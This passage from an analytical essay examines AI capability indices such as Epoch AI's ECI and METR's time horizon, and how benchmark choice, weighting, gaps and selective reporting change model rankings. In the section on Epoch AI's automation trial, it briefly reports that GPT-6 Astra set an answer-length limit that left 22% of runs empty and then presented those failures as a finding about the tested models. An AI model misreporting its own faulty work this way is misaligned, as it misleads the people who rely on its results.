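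Near-copies have a similar effect if AI models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on several related benchmarks at once. The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used include HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and CommonSenseQA 2, which all test commonsense reasoning, and several sets of mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions where possible, which would stop an arbitrary split of a benchmark from changing the weights. Near-copies would still be a problem, because models can do unexpectedly well or badly on a group of related questions whether or not they come from the same benchmark.

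### METR's and Anthropic's indices

METR's time horizon also comes from a logistic curve, but its measure of difficulty is the time that skilled people need for each task. In its basic form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_x (\ln h_x - \ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $h_x$ is the time horizon of AI model $x$. The slope $\beta_x$ belongs to the AI model, whereas each slope in the ECI belongs to a benchmark. The human times give the scale a natural unit, so METR needs no anchors, but it does have to assume that longer tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate.

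Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots of this relationship beside the time horizons, especially as testers add longer tasks.

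METR has since introduced another index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's statistical method in an appendix. The report concerns abilities that could speed up AI research and relies on METR's own evaluations, while the ECI covers more subjects and takes many of its results from other testers. The two indices could therefore reasonably rank different AI models first.

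Anthropic's internal index is much closer to the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that the index first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing that AI model's tests and risks. The index uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, the data cover about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two indices are not directly comparable, and a single unusual AI model can distort the comparison, as C did between A and B.

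The first published version also had the wrong anchor. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October, and it set the October model at 130 when it should have used the June one. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, the October model was about a fifth closer to GPT-5 than the June model was. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake made each point on the scale about 19% smaller, so a model that should have scored 170 would have scored 174.7. Anthropic corrected the anchor in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7.

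## Whether one dimension is enough

An index that estimates one ability per AI model loses little information if the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. The choice of aggregation rule also matters less in that case. If every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, every strictly monotonic rule returns that order, whatever the weights or exponent, and so do majority voting and the Borda count. How closely the rankings from real benchmarks agree depends a good deal on which models are included.

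### Correlation and the first principal component

The *rank correlation* between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the AI models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $m$ AI models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_x d_x^2}{m(m^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_x$ is the difference between AI model $x$'s places on the two benchmarks.

*Principal component analysis* looks at all the benchmarks together. It usually starts by standardising each benchmark's scores, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from one AI model to the next. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the part of the variation in the table that one number per AI model can reproduce. A table is nearly one-dimensional when that share is close to 100%. If all pairs of $n$ benchmarks have the same positive correlation $r$, the share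 is

$$r + \frac{1 - r}{n}.$$

In the running example, Q, P and H rank A, B and C in a cycle, so every pair of benchmarks has a rank correlation of −0.5. A principal component analysis of the ranks gives two components, each with half the variance. Adding three old AI models that finish fourth, fifth and sixth on all three benchmarks raises every correlation to 0.83 and the first component's share of the variance to 89%. The table now looks nearly one-dimensional, but A, B and C are still in a cycle, and the choice of rule still decides which of them comes first.

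### How well real benchmarks agree

In *benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its collection, using only those that shared at least five AI models with each of the others. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (the same analysis elsewhere counts 15). It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI says this points to a common factor that drives AI capabilities.

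With only five shared AI models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 about 12% of the time, so the correlation for any single pair is unreliable. The median over many pairs is more reliable, but it has the problem of the three old AI models. Epoch AI points out that its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and AI models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

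In other collections, the rankings from different tasks agree much more or much less. If no AI models tie, Zhang and Hardt's diversity measure equals $(1 - \bar{r})(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks and $\bar{r}$ is the average rank correlation between them. SuperGLUE's diversity of 0.13 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.85. OpenLLM's diversity of 0.82 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.02, which means its six benchmarks ranked those 100 AI models in nearly unrelated orders.

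The psychologist Charles Spearman described the same kind of pattern in people in 1904. He observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. The first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

AI researchers have also used the pattern for prediction. Ordinary scaling laws predict an AI model's performance from its size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the "observational scaling laws" that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, which instead predict performance on new tasks from a few principal components of benchmark scores. The method's success is evidence that a long list of scores contains only a few numbers' worth of information.

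### Benchmarks agree more than tasks do

Most of these analyses use tables with many missing scores. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) produced a complete table in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight AI models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with both Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model, and a harness from the model's own developer. Across these 16 combinations of model and harness, the first principal component accounted for 67.1% of the variance between benchmarks.

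The next component explained 10.1% of the variance and separated the eight Terminus-2 combinations from the other eight with no overlap, so the largest departure from one dimension came from the software around the AI models. With Terminus-2 alone, the first component's share rose to 73.7%. Its share is somewhat inflated in both analyses. Eight AI models allow at most seven components, so even random scores would put at least a seventh of the variance on the first one. The wide range of ability among these eight, from the small GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, also raises its share.

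Shi and colleagues then repeated the analysis with single tasks as columns. They dropped 731 tasks on which all 16 combinations scored the same, and for the remaining 5,896 the first component held only 32.0%. It is tempting to conclude that one number misses two thirds of what AI models can do, but much of the drop is what averaging would produce anyway. Whether an AI model solves one particular task depends partly on luck and on quirks of the task, and these largely cancel out in a benchmark's average. If any two tasks have a correlation of $r$, and nothing else connects them, the averages of two separate sets of $k$ tasks have a correlation of

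$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and 100 tasks per benchmark, that is 0.98.

The same formula supports a better argument against one dimension. Shi and colleagues' benchmarks had 123 tasks each on average. If the tasks shared one ability and were otherwise unrelated, the first component between benchmarks should have explained well over 90% of the variance, but it explained only 67.1%, or 73.7% with one harness. Tasks in the same benchmark probably also share something else, such as a subject, an answer format or a scoring method. The calculation is rough because some of the benchmarks have very few tasks and 13 are largely saturated. But it fits their finding that the first component within a single benchmark explains 49.5% of the variance on average, compared with 32.0% for all tasks together.

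They also picked benchmarks one at a time, each time taking the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with one of the 12. I don't think this shows 12 separate abilities. The first pick, CodePDE, has only five tasks, and a benchmark that small can look unique just because its scores are noisy. Another, StrongReject, tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests, which depends at least as much on the developer's policy as on capability.

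### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the ECI's data. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and AI models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using those of similar AI models. The first component explained about half the variance. Correlations of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks would give about 75%. The share was lower here perhaps because leaving out older benchmarks narrowed the range of AI models.

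To decide which other components were real, Epoch AI compared their sizes with those from random tables of the same shape. Only the second component was larger than expected from random data, and only slightly. It gives positive weights to benchmarks on which an AI model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The component got its name because the five AI models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

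A borderline component is weak evidence by itself when many of the table's values were filled in. This one is more believable because it matches Anthropic's known work on AI that writes software and acts as an agent.

Researchers using factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, also disagree on the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two results from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog links such conflicts to the choice of tests, which must cover most of the relevant abilities for the number of factors to be meaningful.

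### Four abilities, with people in the table

One dimension is more clearly inadequate when we compare AI models with people on the same tests. Most people get nearly everything right on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Many AI models show the reverse pattern. A single scale would rank a model the same way relative to people on both benchmarks, so it can't fit these results.

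In August 2026 researchers refitted the ECI with four abilities instead of one, and with several groups of people as extra rows, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score of test-taker $x$ on benchmark $j$ becomes

$$g_j + \frac{1 - g_j}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_{j1}\theta_{x1} + \cdots + \lambda_{j4}\theta_{x4} - d_j)}},$$

where $g_j$ is the score from guessing, $\theta_{x1}$ to $\theta_{x4}$ are the four abilities, and the positive numbers $\lambda_{jk}$ say how much benchmark $j$ draws on each. Because the abilities are added up, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never settled on an answer.

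They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
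| Legacy question answering | Older, largely saturated tests | Unclear, since nobody ran the newest AI models on them |

The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit better than the one-ability version did, by about thirty times the margin of error. Some of that gain must come from the human rows, which a single ability was bound to fit badly, so the gain does not show that four abilities are needed to describe AI models alone.

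The estimate of four abilities isn't very reliable either. Only 6% of the cells in the table had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and assume that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic work.

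With four abilities, anyone who wants one ranking again has to decide how much weight to give each ability, a choice that fitting a single ability had seemed to avoid.

### Mathematics, software engineering and the general ECI

Epoch AI also publishes ECI values for particular domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the following values, which predate the change to the Bayesian method, for two of the leading AI models of autumn 2026.

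| AI model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by two points in general but trails by three in software engineering, so a software company that chose by the general score would pick the model that is worse at its work. The next release seems to follow the same pattern. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 professional domains, but called it bad at software engineering.

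These differences are compatible with a table that is almost one-dimensional. Suppose general capability varies across all AI models with a standard deviation of 15 ECI points, and each AI model's value in a domain departs from its general capability by a typical 3 points. The correlation between two domains is then

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 3^2} = 0.96.$$

Among close rivals whose general capability varies by only 2 points, the same departures give $2^2/(2^2 + 3^2) = 0.31$. One number can therefore track progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6 very well but still be a poor guide to which of this month's leading AI models is better at a given job, which is what buyers usually want to know. Epoch AI warns that, in an extreme case, a highly specialised AI model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

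The domain values also raise the question of decomposability, which is whether the general ECI can be calculated from them. GPT-6 Astra's values for mathematics and software engineering average 167, one point above its general ECI, but those two domains are only part of the index. Epoch AI fits the general ECI directly to the benchmark scores, without using the domain values.

Even a full set of domain values would not determine the general value, because the estimate gives more weight to more precise evidence. Imagine that the index had only these two domains, on a common scale with fixed difficulties and slopes. If the standard error is 1 point for mathematics and 2 for software engineering, mathematics gets 80% of the weight, and GPT-6 Astra's general value is 168.8. If the standard errors are swapped, it is 165.2. A rival with 167 in both domains gets 167 in general either way, so it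 could finish above or below GPT-6 Astra without any change in either model's domain values. The ECI therefore fails decomposability as defined in the first section. Publishing a standard error with each domain value would let readers approximate the general value, much as publishing family sizes lets them reconstruct a pooled mean. The match would not be exact, because fitting each domain separately also means estimating the difficulties and slopes of its benchmarks separately.

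### What the shared component might be

Benchmark results can agree even if no single ability underlies them. Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness describes two possibilities that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" case, AI models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do everything.

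History has examples of both narrow and general AI systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, although such training could carry over to other tasks.

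If the shared component is one deep ability, a high ECI should predict strong performance even on tasks that no benchmark covers. On the contingent view, it predicts this only for the kinds of task that developers have chosen to work on.

Kearns proposes a more mundane explanation, which is the size of the AI models. Larger AI models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks can agree simply because both agree with size. Statisticians check for this with a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two benchmarks $i$ and $j$ would agree among AI models of equal size. If $r_{ij}$ is their correlation with each other, and $r_{iz}$ and $r_{jz}$ are their correlations with size, it equals

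$$\frac{r_{ij} - r_{iz}\, r_{jz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{iz}^2)(1 - r_{jz}^2)}}.$$

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 with each other and of 0.85 with size, the partial correlation is only 0.03.

According to Kearns, both of the usual methods are flawed. Factor models from psychology leave out size, which is reasonable for people but not for AI models, and the main "ability" these methods find is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Observational scaling laws assume benchmark scores have no measurement error, so the abilities they extract overfit the particular benchmarks.

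Kearns's *structured capabilities model* is a statistical model which assumes that a language model's size influences several abilities, and that these abilities influence its benchmark scores, with some error. Kearns fitted it, factor models and observational scaling laws to a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. The structured model did better than the factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

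The prediction test is the more persuasive of the two, because a statistical model that only redescribed the scores would have no advantage on new benchmarks. But the disappearance of the dominant factor after adjusting for size doesn't settle whether there is a general ability. Larger AI models may score higher because they have more of an ability that all the tasks use, in which case removing the effect of size would also remove most of the differences in that ability. The adjustment is also hard to make for the AI models at the top of the ECI, because most of their developers keep model sizes secret.

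### A trial on real work

Epoch AI suggests testing the deep view by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that AI models have not trained for, follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Epoch AI has since run a trial fairly close to this test, using tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

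In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six AI models by the standards that apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI models, including the two that by then led the ECI, and found that none met the employee standard.

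This doesn't count against a single dimension as such. The October leaders were also at or near the top of the ECI, as one would expect if there is a general ability, although six AI models are too few to show much. But nobody could have worked out from the ECI how far the leaders would fall short, because its points measure distance from other AI models and have no fixed relation to the standard of an office. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as about two thirds of the way to automation, since the AI models may have met the easier requirements first.

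The trial's selection of tasks also keeps scores down. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that AI models can do, the best models could continue to fail the trial while taking over more of the work.

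## Stability when benchmarks, tasks or results are missing

Every composite score, like those in Epoch AI's trial, depends on the questions, benchmarks and results that go into it. A benchmark may have too few questions, an index may omit benchmarks that would have changed the ranking, and some models may lack results on some benchmarks. Adding questions makes each benchmark's score more precise, but it doesn't show how models would have scored on the omitted benchmarks or supply the missing results.

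### Fewer questions in a benchmark

If an AI model gets a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the *standard error* of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is roughly how far a score would typically move if testers used a new set of $n$ similar questions. C's score of 0.31 on the 100 problems of H has a standard error of 0.046, so C could easily have scored 0.27 or 0.35. Using four times as many problems would halve the standard error.

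In the running example, sampling error alone makes A and B too close to rank. With 100 questions on Q, 300 tasks on P and 100 problems on H, the guess-corrected scores average 0.489 for A and 0.484 for B. The difference has a standard error of 0.031, about seven times the difference itself. Reducing the error to half the difference would take nearly 200 times as many questions. These estimates are somewhat too high, because A and B take the same questions, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.022.

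Shared sources have the opposite effect. Several questions may refer to one passage, and an AI model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If questions come in groups of $m$, and any two in a group have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

If a benchmark asks five questions about each of 20 passages, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions provide only as much information as 33 independent ones. Weak correlations also matter when the groups are large. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, or about 42 per project. A correlation of 0.02 between results within a project would raise the standard error by 35%. *BenchScope* found slight signs of such grouping in the results of 134 AI agents, where about 1% of the variation separated agents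 that did better on Django from those that did better on Sphinx, two of the 12 projects. Neuhof and Benjamini showed that such grouping can widen the range of ranks that an AI model might plausibly hold.

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so researchers look for small subsets that give nearly the same score. A random 100 questions would estimate a score of 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) did better by using earlier AI models' answers to choose 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, and estimated full scores to within about 2 points on average. That is enough to tell a weak AI model from a strong one, but not to separate two that are a point apart. The selection may also work less well for a new AI model whose strengths differ from those of the earlier ones.

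Covering every topic doesn't guarantee a representative subset. *BenchScope* measures how varied a set of tasks is by its *effective dimensionality*,

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance that the $i$th principal component explains. It equals 1 if a single component explains everything, and $K$ if $K$ components explain equal shares. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 100 tasks that all used one software library had a value of about 18, and 100 tasks from seven libraries had about 19. Choosing the 100 tasks with the most similar results reduced it to about 10. The absolute values are too high, since only eight of the full benchmark's components stood out from chance, but the comparison suggests that designers should look at how tasks separate AI models, and not just at their subjects.

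### Near-ties and the mix of questions

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how well small leads hold up when the questions change. They used answers from open AI models in five families, such as Llama and Qwen. Some questions favour a family, meaning its models do better on them than equally able models from other families. Zheng and Yang split the developers into two halves and used the models from one half to find these questions. They kept the half of the questions that favoured any family least, and reweighted them so that each subject and difficulty level counted as much as before. Then they used the reweighted questions to rank the other developers' models.

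The table covers pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. For comparison, Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by the family-neutral half | Reversed by a typical random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
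| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

A coin toss would reverse 50% of the pairs, so on MMLU-Pro a lead of up to one point barely predicted which model would lead on the family-neutral questions. Large leads reversed much less often, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. On WinoGrande the selection made no difference, probably because the benchmark has only 1,267 questions and any half of it gives noisy scores.

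The family-neutral ranking isn't necessarily better, because a question may favour a family whose developers taught it that skill, and removing such questions removes real differences. No family gained consistently from the change. Part of the effect doesn't come from differences between families, since near-ties within a family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than under random halves on the same four benchmarks. Zheng and Yang ask anyone who reports a lead of less than one point to show that it holds when the mix of questions changes.

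### Fewer benchmarks

Leaving out one benchmark at a time changes the example a great deal.

| Benchmarks used | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P and H | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.470 | A, B, C |
| P and H | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.405 | C, B, A |
| Q and H | 0.533 | 0.417 | 0.455 | A, C, B |
| Q and P | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.550 | B, A, C |

Dropping Q puts C first, and dropping H puts B first. A stays first only when the dropped benchmark is P, its weakest relative to the others.

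A *bootstrap* tests the same thing by randomly drawing as many benchmarks as the original table has, with repeats allowed. Three benchmarks give 27 equally likely draws. A comes first in 16 of them, B in 7 and C in 4, so A is only slightly more likely than not to stay first.

One can also calculate a standard error for the choice of benchmarks. A leads B by 0.133 on Q and 0.100 on H, and trails by 0.220 on P. The standard deviation of these three numbers is 0.195, and dividing it by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a standard error of 0.11 for the average lead, nearly four times the error from the limited number of questions. An evaluator with money to spend should therefore add a fourth benchmark before adding questions to the existing three.

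Both checks treat the benchmarks as a random sample from a larger pool, which they rarely are. Near-identical benchmarks are a particular problem because when one is left out, the other stays in, and the ranking looks more stable than it is. Leaving out a whole task family at a time is a better test.

How much a ranking changes depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If $n$ standardised benchmarks all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the average of $k$ of them correlates with the average of all $n$ at

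$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)}{n\,\big(1 + (k-1)r\big)}}.$$

If scores are standardized and every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the average of four benchmarks out of six has a correlation of 0.98 with the average of all six when $r$ is 0.7, and 0.88 when $r$ is 0.1. Benchmarks agree less among close rivals than across all AI models, so the order at the top can be unstable even when the ranking as a whole hardly changes.

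When only one of two benchmarks remains, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. *BenchScope* proves that no total with positive weights can have a higher correlation than this with both benchmarks at once. Among 188 mostly well-known AI models, it found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. A total of the two can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.42 with both. Across all 4,576 AI models on the same leaderboard, the correlation between the benchmarks was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87.

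In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argued that a method can gain a reputation as the best because of the tasks its field happens to use. When they recalculated the rankings on SuperGLUE and other suites with different subsets of tasks, the winner often changed.

### What BenchScope found on a leaderboard

*BenchScope* repeated this kind of test on a much larger table, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard from the AI company Hugging Face. The table covers six benchmarks and 4,576 AI models, and its effective dimensionality was 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro, which ranks AI models almost exactly as BBH does, changed that value by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark did.

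The table compares smaller sets of benchmarks with the full set of six. *Kendall's τ* is the share of pairs of AI models that keep their order minus the share that swap. If there are no ties, the last column can be calculated from τ.

| Benchmarks kept | Kendall's τ | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 2.7% |
| Best four (IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro) | 0.943 | 2.9% |
| IFEval, MATH and MuSR | 0.837 | 8.2% |
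| Worst four | 0.764 | 11.8% |

A set of three benchmarks chosen to overlap as little as possible preserved the ranking better than the worst set of four, but only five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

Removing MMLU-Pro alone left nine of the top ten AI models in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A move of 100 places is only about 2% of this list, and a small change in score can cause one when thousands of models have similar scores. The change of leader is more serious, because MMLU-Pro seemed to add less than any other benchmark.

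*BenchScope* then drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several degrees of spread.

| Typical weight of one benchmark | How often the leader changed |
|---|---|
| 12% to 21% | 12% |
| 10% to 23% | 19% |
| 3% to 31% (every combination equally likely) | 38% |
| Most of the weight on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

The ranges in the first three rows cover one standard deviation either side of equal weights. The paper's headline figure is 38%, with 23 AI models reaching first place. Many of those draws use weights more uneven than any index maker would choose, so the 12% and 19% are better guides to ordinary disagreements about weights. Both figures are still high for changes that few readers would notice. The usual leader ranked only 441st on MATH, so its first place depended on doing fairly well across the benchmarks.

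The paper also concludes that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights does. Its figures don't quite establish that, because it measures the effect of benchmark choice by how many pairs of models swap places and the effect of weights by how often the top model changes. The two choices also differ only in degree, since omitting a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

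*BenchScope* sorted AI models by total score and measured effective dimensionality for 500 models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The benchmarks disagree more about the strongest models than about those just below them, perhaps because the leading developers concentrated on different skills. This disagreement helps explain why the top of the ranking is less stable than the rest.

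### Gaps in the table

Missing results distort a combined score most when an evaluator simply averages the available scores. Suppose the developer of D, the weak AI model from earlier sections, publishes only its result on the four-option questions.

| AI model | Q | P | H | Mean of published scores | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.867 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| B | 0.733 | 0.620 | 0.100 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
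| C | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| D | 0.667 | (0.300, unpublished) | (0.050, unpublished) | 0.667 | 0.339 |

D ranks first because it skipped the hard tests. If all its results were public, it would rank last by a wide margin. If D weren't in the table, any of the other three could take first place by withholding its score on H.

The simplest remedy is to drop incomplete rows. This leaves D without a score, though the other three stay in their proper order. It also fails on mostly empty tables, like the one behind the first version of the ECI. Dropping incomplete columns keeps D but leaves only Q, which ranks D above C.

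Evaluators can instead fill the gaps. If they use the average of the other AI models' scores in each column, D gets 0.459 and drops to last place, just behind C. This treats D as average on tests where it is actually poor. The filled-in values also look as certain as real results unless evaluators try a range of values and report how the ranking varies. Filling the gaps with zeros removes the benefit of withholding results, but it penalises older AI models that nobody ran on new benchmarks.

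*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) fills in missing ranks instead of missing scores. For each benchmark, it averages over every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. It then adds up the results with the Borda count. On P, the known order is B, C, A, and D is equally likely to be in any of the four places around them. B therefore beats D with probability 3/4, C with 1/2 and A with 1/4, so D gets 1.5 points. Over the three benchmarks, B has 5 points, A 4.75, C 4.25 and D 4.

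The method needs no common unit and stops D from winning. But D would get only 1 point if all its results were known, so it still gains 3 points from the missing ones. The gaps also break the tie between A and B, even though both have complete results.

An item response model accounts for how hard the missing tests were. With equal slopes and the log-odds of the guess-corrected scores, D's result on Q puts it 0.40 below the average ability of A, B and C, and the order is A, C, B, D. This is the most sensible of the remedies, and it can also give D's estimate a wide margin of error, which the others don't. But it still overestimates D's ability. With all twelve scores, D would be 0.92 below the average, because the gap between D and the others is larger on the two tests it didn't take.

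### Selective reporting

Item response models can handle gaps that depend only on results in the table. Statisticians call these gaps *missing at random*. For example, testers may not run a weak AI model on advanced mathematics because it failed easier problems. Those failures are in the table, so the estimate accounts for them. The condition fails when a developer runs a test, sees a poor score and leaves it out, because the gap then depends on the missing score itself. This can't be detected from the rest of the table.

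Suppose a developer runs an AI model on ten benchmarks, its scores differ from their expected values by independent noise of 5 percentage points, and the developer publishes only the four that came out best relative to expectation. On average, those four scores will be roughly 4.5 points too high. Near the middle of a benchmark's curve, that error corresponds to a little under one ECI point if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 2.2 points if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The four published results would also agree with one another more closely than four chosen at random, so readers couldn't detect the selection from the scatter in the scores.

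The ECI is vulnerable to selective reporting because, as Ho and colleagues point out, it can be calculated from existing results. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, and that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. It therefore adds tests that it runs itself and scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the developer selected two of an AI model's four equally informative scores, the inflation is about half what it would be if the developer had selected all four.

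Requiring every AI model to be tested on a fixed core of benchmarks would be a stronger safeguard, because developers could no longer choose what to leave out. But the core would have to change as benchmarks saturate, and each change would bring back the problem of linking old results to new ones.

### A published value that moved by three points

GPT-6 Astra's ECI is an example of how these problems affect a published index. It was 166 when Lee first compared the model with its rivals, and by October 23 *The Epoch Brief* listed it as 169.

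| AI model | Value in Lee's comparison | Value on October 23 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 |

The change to a Bayesian method is an unlikely cause because of its timing. GPT-6 Astra's score had already been 169 for weeks when Epoch AI announced the change in November, and Bogaart and colleagues still gave it as 169 afterwards.

New data is the more likely cause, though not necessarily new results for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 rose by two points over the same period, which suggests a shared cause, such as new estimates of how hard certain benchmarks are. GPT-6 Astra's additional one-point rise could come from its own new results or from rounding. The set of benchmarks has also grown. Epoch AI's overview gives 41, while the list it generates from its current calculation has 59.

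Capability scores for newly released AI models are especially likely to be revised, because these models have few results and a single informative one can change the estimate. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier gives a capability estimate of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176, with an uncertainty of 4. By these figures, it would take about 28 results as uncertain as the second to match the precision of the first. The number of benchmarks an AI model has been tested on is therefore a poor guide to how precise its capability estimate is.

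GPT-6 Astra's three-point rise looks compatible with the stated margins of error. In September, Epoch AI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 (90% interval 158.7 to 164.4) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). If GPT-6 Astra's interval was about as wide, 169 was just inside it.

That comparison is too lenient, however. The interval describes how far the estimate may be from the true capability, while a revision only changes the estimate, and most of the data stay the same. If the intervals are accurate and the new data add to the old, a typical revision has a standard deviation of

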